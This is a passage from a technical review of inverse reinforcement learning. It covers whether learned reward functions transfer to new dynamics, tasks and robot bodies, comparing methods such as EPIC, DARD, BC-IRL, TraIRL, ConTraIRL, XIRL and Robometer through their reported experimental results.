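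Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, instead let the learner give up when it can no longer work out what to do from the demonstrations. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the expert's states in the new one. Dashcam videos from another city, for example, show where a driver went but not how the driver steered.

For deterministic policies, the algorithm keeps every candidate that agrees with all the training demonstrations. It picks one to follow and uses the recordings from the new environment to choose a few others as *validators*. The learner stops at the first state where any validator would act differently. With enough data, the learner rarely stops in the training environment and incurs little extra cost before stopping in the new one, no matter how much the dynamics differ.

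With a million candidate policies, the guarantee requires about 2.1 million trajectories from each environment to keep both the stopping rate and the extra cost below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, where the extra cost is measured as a fraction of the largest possible cost. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task.

The guarantee counts only costs before the learner stops, so a learner that stops immediately in the new environment satisfies it without doing anything useful. The basic version also assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both environments, although an extension allows some difference. If the learner needs a different policy under the new dynamics, it has no reward from which to work one out.

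## Transfer tests in simulated control

As the results on the disabled ant suggested, a low score in the target can come from a bad reward or from a learner that failed to optimise a good one. The reward can be bad because it contains an unidentified component, such as averaged shaping, or because the neural network representing it gives wrong values in unfamiliar states, which can happen even if the dynamics stay the same. A few control runs help to tell these causes apart.

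| Control run | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|
| Train a policy on the true reward in the target | The optimiser failed, or the target is a harder task |
| Train a new policy on the learned reward in the source | The reward is wrong or hard to optimise even without new dynamics |
| Run the copied source policy in the target | The new dynamics require different behaviour, so the test is a real one |

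Retraining in the source environment is necessary because, as with AIRL, a policy trained alongside the reward may have learned from earlier versions of the reward that are not used to train a new policy.

If the learner does badly in the target environment, the experimenter can also take a policy trained there on the true reward and score it with the learned reward. If this policy has a higher learned return than the learner's policy, the optimiser missed a better solution, and if it has a lower one, the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour.

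### Rewards that fail in the original environment

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, retrained policies in the shifting maze, where Fu and colleagues had reported that state-only AIRL succeeded. The policy that AIRL trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.43 in the original maze, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the final AIRL reward in the same maze, as a control, averaged −27.3. Policies trained on the AIRL reward with the wall moved averaged −22.7, compared with −6.59 for policies trained on the true reward. Since the AIRL reward did no better in the maze where it was learned, the −22.7 is not evidence that the new dynamics caused the failure.

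McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied such failures in more detail in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A program that knew the true reward compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips of Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot, and a network learned a reward that fit the program's choices. Meanwhile, a policy trained on this learned reward and supplied new clips.

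The researchers varied this policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards, froze them and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer raised its true return but lowered the new policies' returns.

The researchers suspect that the clips caused the problem. After 8 million steps of practice, the policy was running well in most of the clips, so the network learned little about the bad or mediocre movement that a new policy starts with. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good movement.

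Another of their experiments rules out the optimiser as the cause by computing the soft-optimal policy for each learned reward exactly. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separated an inside half, where the agent should stay, from an outside half. With a single reward network, some of the recomputed policies did much better than the original one, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The original policy had rarely gone outside, so the network had little data from there and sometimes gave an outside cell the highest reward in the grid. The recomputed policy then headed for that cell.

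Averaging the rewards of five networks solved the problem. Every recomputed policy did at least as well as the original, probably because the networks seldom make the same large mistake in the same cell.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found similar failures in rewards learned from demonstrations. The researchers used a GAIL-based algorithm to learn state-only rewards from 100 expert trajectories per robot. When they trained new policies on the final rewards under the same dynamics, the ant's return was negative, and three other robots' returns levelled off well below the expert's.

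The proposed remedy, IRL++, makes three main changes. It trains the discriminator on all of the learner's past behaviour, not only the latest. It averages five discriminators, each trained on data from a different learner. It also occasionally restarts a learner from scratch, so that the reward has to remain useful to untrained learners. With these changes, new policies did much better, though training was still slow for some robots.

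Sapora and colleagues added potential shaping to the finished reward so that new policies would learn from it faster. They searched for a potential by trial and error over 300 generations of 64 candidates, scoring each candidate by how quickly a new policy improved. This search requires 19,200 shortened training runs, which is practical only in a simulator that needs little compute.

They then changed the dynamics in two ways. In one test, the robots took a random action 5 per cent of the time. In the other, the researchers randomly varied limb lengths and joint ranges to make ten variants of each robot. New policies trained on the IRL++ reward outperformed copied policies in both tests, and shaping improved the new policies further. This kind of shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so part of the shortfall without shaping must have come from the optimiser.

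More recent work suggests that the amount of retraining matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated McKinney and colleagues' test on flawed rewards that its method had corrected. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But on the glucose task, performance fell when a new policy trained for many more steps than the method had used while correcting the reward.

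### Training a reward through its policy

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, tried to make rewards useful for retraining from the start. Maximum-entropy methods adjust a reward until it separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, so it can end up high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces. Each round has two steps:

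1. The policy's parameters θ take a step that increases its return under the current reward R_ψ, giving θ'(ψ) = θ + α∇J(θ; R_ψ), where α is the step size.
2. The reward's parameters ψ take a step that reduces the average squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's, E[(π_θ'(s) − a)²].

Suppose the expert steers 10 degrees left at some point and the learner, after its update, steers 5. The squared difference is 25. The algorithm calculates how this number would change if the reward were slightly higher in each state the learner visited. It then raises the reward in the states where a higher reward would have made the learner steer further left. The expert's actions affect the policy only through the reward.

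In the first test, a point had to reach the centre of a square, and the demonstrations started from the four corners. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward along these paths, while BC-IRL learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the centre from every direction. The researchers then trained new policies from starting points that the demonstrations didn't cover. The average squared final distance from the goal was 0.04 with the BC-IRL reward and 0.53 with the AIRL reward.

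But training on the AIRL reward for three times as long reduced the distance to 0.08. The reward already peaked near the right place, but the new policies had not yet reached it. Guided cost learning, another maximum-entropy method, failed the retraining control. The policy trained alongside its reward reached the goal exactly, but new policies with the same starting points ended at a squared distance of 2.07.

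BC-IRL also had trouble with this control when an obstacle blocked the way. Its original policy ended at 0.08, where lower is better, while new policies ended at 0.62. From new starting points the figure was 0.79, barely better than the 0.83 of an exact maximum-entropy method.

The harder test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a goal, and the 100 demonstrations used goals in a cube with 20-centimetre sides. New policies trained on either method's reward reached goals in the same cube at least 96 per cent of the time, so both rewards passed the retraining control. The researchers then drew starting positions and goals from larger cubes.

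| Side of the cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Copied BC-IRL policy | Copied AIRL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% |

Retraining on the BC-IRL reward beat copying the policy in every case. In the largest cube, though, retraining on the AIRL reward did no better than copying the AIRL policy. For goals just outside the original cube, new policies trained on the AIRL reward succeeded every time, but the old AIRL policy succeeded only 5 per cent of the time after further training.

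In the experiments, BC-IRL looked only one policy update ahead, so it favoured rewards that give useful guidance immediately. This probably explains its success with new starts and goals, but it may be a drawback under new dynamics, which Szot and colleagues didn't test. If a new wall blocks the direct route, a reward that rises steadily towards the goal could leave a learner stuck in front of the wall, because going around means accepting lower rewards for a while.

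### Predicting transfer without training a policy

Training policies is slow, and the result depends on the optimiser. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the learned reward with the true one directly, using a measure called *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

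where S, A and S' are a state, an action and another state drawn at random, independently of each other. To see how this works, suppose that shaping raises the potential of s. This lowers the reward of every move out of s by the same amount, including both R(s,a,s') and the average R(s,A,S'). The formula subtracts one from the other, so the change disappears. The term for s' works in the same way, and the last term removes constants.

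EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. *STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC has the same form as the STARC distance described earlier, except that the STARC distance also ignores differences due to S'-redistribution, which it can do only for a particular transition law. EPIC counts these differences, so it can detect rewards that agree only under the source dynamics.

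Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards for walking past a cliff. Both rewards have the same optimal policy on firm ground, so watching trained policies there would suggest that they are equivalent. On slippery ground, a safer route becomes optimal under one of them. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

A small EPIC distance limits the regret under any dynamics:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

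where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures how well the sample covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. For the town with 100 states and three manoeuvres, an evenly spread sample guarantees only that K is at most 30,000. At γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.001 would then allow a regret of 4,800 times the size of the reward. In practice, the measure is useful only if it predicts returns much better than this bound suggests.

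Gleave and colleagues tested that in the shifting maze. The distances below use transitions from a random policy in the original maze.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
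| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones. But it doesn't rank the good ones correctly in the changed maze, where the reward learned from comparisons did best, even better than the true reward.

Mirage is a reward designed to have a misleadingly small distance from the true reward. It equals the true reward except at one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the distance is small on random data. The distance rose to 0.397 when half-expert, half-random data covered the far side of the wall.

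Every reward that failed in the changed maze had also failed in the original one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether EPIC can predict failures that appear only in the changed maze, such as those caused by harmful averaged shaping.

EPIC also needs rewards for impossible moves. Because it draws S and S' independently, it may ask what reward a robot gets for teleporting across a room. A network trained on real movement has no basis for an answer. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed *DARD* (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to avoid this. It uses the formula

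C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')],

where a transition model supplies S' as a possible next state after s, and S'' as a possible next state after s'. Shaping still cancels. The last term pairs S' with an S'' that follows s' instead, so that move may not be quite possible, but it is far closer to real movement than teleporting.

On a simulated robot arm, policies trained on a reward learned from labels had an average return of 82.3, about the same as the 82.4 for the true reward. Policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons averaged only 32.8. EPIC measured the two learned rewards' distances from the true reward as 0.182 and 0.165, so it ranked the worse one as better. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, but the small gap gave little indication of such a large drop in return. In a game of avoiding bouncing balls, the two rewards led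 to returns of 12.0 and 10.8. Their DARD distances were 0.028 and 0.110, while their EPIC distances were both about 0.69. DARD's distances were similar when it used a learned transition model.

DARD did badly in the original version of the maze that Gleave and colleagues used. It gave a reward learned from labels a distance of 0.195 from the true reward, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. Each step in the maze is so short that neighbouring moves have almost the same true reward, so when DARD's formula subtracts one from another, mostly network noise remains. When the researchers made the steps five times as long, DARD's distance fell to 0.016.

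More importantly for transfer, DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay about the same. Wulfe and colleagues built a test reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward for possible moves and is random noise for impossible ones. DARD rates it as perfect, while EPIC puts it 0.529 from the true reward on the robot arm. DARD's rating is right as long as the dynamics don't change, but if new dynamics make some of the impossible moves possible, EPIC's result is the useful one. A designer who knows the target dynamics could run DARD with the target's transition model, but the network would again have to evaluate moves that weren't in its training data.

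Later work has not settled on a replacement. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) finds that DARD is still very sensitive to transitions missing from the sample. It notes that some STARC distances track worst-case regret slightly better than EPIC and DARD, but they require computing value functions, which takes much more work.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work that systematically varies dynamics studies learners that already have the true reward. ODRL, a 2024 benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, changes gravity, friction or the robot's body in simulation. *RIFT* (2026) uses it to halve gravity, halve friction, or alter one body part, such as by halving the length of a simulated ant's lower legs. *MOBODY* (2025) sets gravity and friction to between a tenth and five times their normal values. Both papers study offline reinforcement learning, in which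 the learner gets recorded experience that includes the rewards.

These results roughly show how much performance may drop even when the reward is correct. In *MOBODY*'s tests on the ant, the best normalised score of any method was 62 at half the normal friction and 31 at five times normal. If an IRL experiment reported a similar drop without comparing against a policy trained on the true reward, readers could easily blame the learned reward by mistake.

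*ConTraIRL* (2026) varies the dynamics and goals of four simulated robots independently, learns rewards from some combinations and tests them on others. Each test trains a policy on the learned reward and scores it with the true one. This design is better than testing on a single altered ant, although a method trained on several dynamics has an easier task than one trained only on the source.

Other recent tests are much weaker. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduces PIRO, which limits how far the reward can move in each update. The paper reports average returns for nine tasks without new dynamics. Its only test of new dynamics adds wind to a simulated lunar lander, and it presents the results as pictures of landings, most of them successful. The pictures can't show whether the failures come from the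 learned reward or from the wind, which might also cause some policies trained on the true reward to fail.

A good score in one target is also limited evidence that a learned reward will work in another. In further tests in their sepsis simulator, Hao and colleagues measured how much the dynamics changed, which few robot experiments do. The total variation distance between source and target averaged 0.088, with a maximum of 0.157. Their two coupled estimators could perform about equally well in the target even though one recovered the reward noticeably less accurately. The less accurate reward could still do worse under a different change in dynamics.

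The findings of failure to retrain have held up well since 2020, across different algorithms, robots and kinds of data. The older comparisons between algorithms are less reliable because they often use AIRL as a baseline, and its results vary widely. In Chen and colleagues' tests with a single demonstration, AIRL scored 991 on the ordinary ant, compared with the expert's 5,926, and 73 on a two-legged walker, compared with the expert's 5,525. Beating a baseline under new dynamics is weak evidence that a reward transfers if the baseline can't imitate the expert even under the original dynamics.

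## Transfer tests across tasks, bodies and robots

A new task, body or physical machine changes more than the dynamics, so a learned reward can fail for more than one reason. Suppose the mug is on the left in every demonstration of picking it up. The demonstrations fit both "pick up the mug" and "pick up whatever is on the left", so part of the reward is unidentified, and the learned reward can favor the wrong object once the mug is on the right. If a camera-based reward fails because it doesn't detect the mug in poor light, the error is in estimating the state, not in inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

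### Rewards over shared abstract states

Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, learn a reward from two versions of a task and reuse it in a third. One of their sources is a Half-Cheetah whose rear leg ignores commands, and the other is one whose front leg does. In the target, both legs work. Their method, TraIRL, repeats four steps:

1. An encoder network shared by both sources compresses each state from 17 numbers to 10, called the *abstract state*. A separate decoder for each source tries to reconstruct the original state.
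2. A discriminator learns to tell the experts' abstract states from the learners'.
3. A small reward network, which sees only the abstract state, learns to rise and fall with the discriminator's output.
4. A learner in each source improves its policy on this reward.

The researchers then froze the reward and used it to train a new policy in the target, without any demonstrations from the target. They also tried learning rewards from one cheetah at a time. The table gives true returns.

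| Reward learned from | Rear leg disabled | Front leg disabled | Both legs working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear leg disabled | 4,867 | 533 | 3,159 |
| Front leg disabled | 832 | 5,319 | 3,352 |
| Both legs working | 2,684 | 3,018 | 6,212 |
| Both disabled cheetahs | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
| Expert, trained on the true reward | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

The healthy cheetah reached about half the expert's return with a reward learned from one disabled cheetah, and 91 per cent with a reward learned from both. This could be because a single disabled cheetah always drags the same leg when it runs fast, so the learned reward may depend on either the speed or the dragging. The second cheetah limps differently, so speed is what they have in common. Consistent with this, Gui and Doshi found that forward speed affected the abstract state more than any other input did.

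The size of TraIRL's advantage is less certain. I2L, the best of three competing methods, scored 4,513 in the target. TraIRL scored 5,835 with a weight of 0.1 on one term of the encoder's training objective, but only 4,541 and 4,548 with weights of 0.05 and 0.25. The paper's text also gives 4,746 for the setting that its table lists as 5,835. The discriminator's gradient penalty was set to 10. A penalty of 1 did better in both sources but scored 3,228 in the target, so a designer who didn't know the target's true reward would have had no reason to prefer 10.

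The paper's theory gives little assurance that a learned reward will transfer well. Under its definition, a reward is transferable if a policy trained on it in the source visits abstract states similar to those the best policy visits in the target. This definition doesn't involve a policy trained on the reward in the target, so it places no limit on target regret. Compressing the state also forces states with the same code to have the same reward, which helps only if their true rewards are equal too.

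On ants with two disabled legs, TraIRL's new policies scored 2,918 and 3,157 in two targets, compared with 2,585 and 2,618 for I2L and 3,369 and 3,591 for the experts. But TraIRL failed when the target required a movement that no source had shown, because the sources had no data on the relevant states. In one test, leg 0 was disabled in both source ants and was the only working leg in the target. TraIRL scored 152, about as badly as the other methods, while the expert scored 1,655. One expert trajectory from the target raised TraIRL's score to 1,397.

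Gui and Doshi also transferred a reward from the ant to Half-Cheetah, which has a different body and different state variables. They trained a new encoder to translate the cheetah's states into the ant's abstract ones. The new policy scored 5,379 with one expert trajectory from the cheetah to guide the translation, and 4,822 without one. Even without the expert trajectory, the algorithm was in effect told the goal, because the researchers edited the learner's own recordings to show a high forward speed and used them as examples of success.

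Changing the task was harder. In Assistive Gym, which simulates robots helping people with disabilities, the reward was learned from demonstrations of feeding a person who sat still and a person with tremors, then tested on scratching an itch. The learned reward alone led to a return of −20.1, slightly worse than I2L's −19.6. Adding a fixed bonus for reaching the goal raised the return to −3.8, compared with −10.1 for I2L with the same bonus and −1.2 for the expert. The paper calls this reward shaping, but a bonus for goal states is not potential shaping. The bonus supplies the part of the reward that the feeding demonstrations could not, and without a run using only the bonus, it is hard to tell how much the learned reward contributed.

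More varied sources seemed to help. With eight feeding and scratching tasks as sources, some with a disabled wrist joint, TraIRL's returns on four versions of a drinking task ranged from 25.0 to 29.8, compared with 20.1 to 24.4 for I2L and 25.7 to 35.7 for the experts.

### Separate codes for dynamics and goals

*ConTraIRL* handles changes of goal and changes of dynamics separately. The target task combines a goal and dynamics that have each appeared in a source task, but never together. For example, Half-Cheetah has to run forwards on both legs after demonstrations of running backwards on both legs and forwards on one.

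Two encoders turn each state into two codes. Training pushes one code to ignore the goal and the other to ignore the dynamics. Each state also has a phase label ψ, one of 20 stages of the behaviour, which comes from rules that the designers wrote for each environment. The reward is

R(s,d,g,ψ) = Φ_d(s,d)·z_d(ψ) + Φ_g(s,g)·z_g(ψ),

where d and g label the dynamics and the goal, and Φ_d and Φ_g are the two codes. The vector z_d(ψ) is the average code of expert states in the same phase with the same dynamics, and z_g(ψ) is the average for the same goal. The learner earns most when its codes point in the same direction as these averages.

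On four simulated robots, ConTraIRL reached 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's return in the target environments. The best competing method for each robot reached 89 to 92 per cent, and TraIRL reached 50 to 57 per cent. When the dynamics varied but the goal stayed the same, TraIRL did about as well as ConTraIRL. In the Assistive Gym tests, a pillar stood in one of ten places around the robot. ConTraIRL succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts at new combinations of pillar position and task, compared with 31 per cent for the next best method and 4 per cent for TraIRL.

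These scores depend heavily on demonstrations from the target. Every method received 20 per cent of the states in one of the target expert's trajectories. On Half-Cheetah, cutting that to 10 per cent lowered ConTraIRL's return from 95 to 53 per cent of the expert's. Its return was 27 per cent of the expert's with 5 per cent of the states, and 4 per cent with none. ConTraIRL trains the target policy alongside the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new policy could learn from the finished reward.

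ConTraIRL's results are therefore better evidence about imitation with few target demonstrations than about reward transfer. Half of its reward also depends on the dynamics by design, even though the demonstrator's goal of running forwards doesn't depend on which legs work. A robot with a new kind of fault would have no average z_d to compare with.

### Learning from videos of other bodies

A video of a person shows how objects move but not which commands would make a robot move them the same way. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, therefore learned a reward from images alone. Their encoder takes a frame from one video, finds the best match in a video of another body doing the same task, and then looks for the best match back in the first video. Training adjusts the encoder until this round trip ends near the frame where it began, so that frames at the same stage of the task get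 similar codes. The reward is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ,

where φ(s) is the code of the current image, g is the average code of the videos' last frames and κ sets the scale.

Their main test, in simulation, was to sweep three objects into a zone. The four bodies were a gripper and sticks of three lengths. The long stick could push all three objects at once and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper took 111. The researchers learned a reward from three of the bodies and used it to train a policy for the fourth, which learned faster than with the other learned rewards they tried. In a second test, they learned a reward from videos of people pushing an object. A simulated robot arm learned the same task faster with this reward than with the task's own reward for success. They did not train a policy on a physical robot.

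A progress reward that ignores actions avoids averaged shaping, but it can still reflect the demonstrators' dynamics. Suppose the people in the videos carry a cup through a narrow gap, and the robot is too wide to follow. Waiting at the gap looks like being nearly finished, so the reward there is −0.1 per step. The way round takes five steps that look like early stages of the task and have a reward of −0.8 each, after which the robot reaches the goal and the reward is 0. The robot waits at the gap because, at γ = 0.9, waiting forever has a return of −1 and the detour has a return of about −3.3.

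If the designer rewards the robot with 1 for each step at the goal and uses the same progress measure only as a shaping potential, the detour earns about 5.9 more than waiting. A misleading measure could then only slow learning. This repair requires a separate, reliable signal of success.

XIRL also assumes that every video shows a success. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) extends the setting to include videos of failures.

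Some more recent methods assume that the object's path is what matters, so they don't need to infer the goal. *X-Sim* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a simulation from a video of a person and rewards a robot for moving the object as the person did. The researchers train a policy on this reward in the simulation, then train a second policy to reproduce its behaviour from camera images. Across five tasks, task progress was 30 per cent better on average than with methods that tracked the person's hands or used other simulation-based training.

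In *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly reward a robot hand for moving an object through the positions and orientations shown in a single video of a person. They also use the person's hand position before the movement to start and guide practice in simulation. Their method outperformed replaying a fixed motion adjusted to the object's position by 55 per cent, and imitation with artificially varied data by 68 per cent. Neither study tests whether demonstrations can identify a reward, because the designers chose the reward's form. For example, if the person also cared about holding a cup gently, the cup's path might not show it.

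*GenFlowRL* (2025) also compares object motion with that in human videos. In four tasks on a physical arm, its reward rose steadily as the arm made motions that followed the human ones. These motions were fixed in advance, so the check does not show what a policy would do to get a higher reward.

### Reward models on physical robots

The newest robot rewards come from large vision-language models, which take a video and a written instruction and can judge many tasks. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one such model on over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. For each frame of a successful recording, the model learns to predict what fraction of the task is complete, with the fraction of time elapsed as the label. It also learns to predict which of two recordings does the task better, so it can train on failures without progress labels.

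The researchers tested it on 976 recordings of six bodies, three of them absent from the training data. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31 at ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The improvement barely showed on a common test of whether the reward rises during a successful video, where all three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.95. Since more varied recordings helped so much, gaps in the training data probably explain many of the original errors.

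Unlike many tests of video rewards, this one included training policies on physical robots. On one arm, training with Robometer's reward raised an existing policy's success rate from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes. *RoboReward* (2026), an earlier model that grades whole episodes from 1 to 5, raised it to 55 per cent. On a two-stage task, the success rate was 70 per cent with Robometer. With RoboReward it was 20 per cent, no better than before training. RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but the differences are large.

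Robometer had not been trained on a second robot, the SO-101. The researchers used Robometer's rewards to train policies for two tasks on this robot from a fixed set of recordings of expert and clumsy attempts. On average, these policies succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward. This is evidence of transfer to a new body, but the researchers did not isolate a change in dynamics, so the result can't show how much averaged shaping or any other unidentified component matters.

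Much of the remaining difficulty seems to lie in judging what happened. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of physical robots. The models' step-by-step scores tracked how far along an attempt was more closely than whether the task's conditions held. No model's output indicated that the camera had missed the decisive moment. The paper also describes a test called CriticHack, in which training a policy on a frozen reward raised both its success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

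A learned reward can also favour the wrong object because the demonstrations fit more than one reward (a problem of identifiability), as with the mug on the left. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) is meant to address this by using a language model to infer a person's intention from comparisons of preferred and rejected behaviour. The method then gives a new state the reward of a training state that is equivalent for that intention. In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, it beat methods that matched states by appearance or by word meaning. The language model's outside knowledge of what people usually want can resolve an ambiguity that the demonstrations leave open, but its inference may be wrong for someone who wants something unusual.

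### The cost of a clean test on hardware

To measure the harm from an unidentified reward component on a physical robot, an experimenter would have to learn a reward, freeze it, change only the dynamics (for instance, by adding weight to the arm), and train new policies from scratch. Including the controls used in simulation would multiply the number of training runs.

These tests take a lot of robot time. Robometer's 45-minute run covered 10,000 steps, started from a policy that already succeeded a fifth of the time, and needed people to reset the scene between attempts. At that pace, a million steps, the shortest training run in McKinney and colleagues' Half-Cheetah experiment, would take about 75 hours. Training in simulation, as Dan, Lum and their colleagues did, saves most of this time but adds the simulator's errors to any change in dynamics being studied.

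Target regret can't be calculated with human demonstrators either, so robot studies usually report success rates. Setting a cup down gently and slamming it down both count as successes, so a learned reward that omits the person's preference for gentleness can still produce a 100% success rate.
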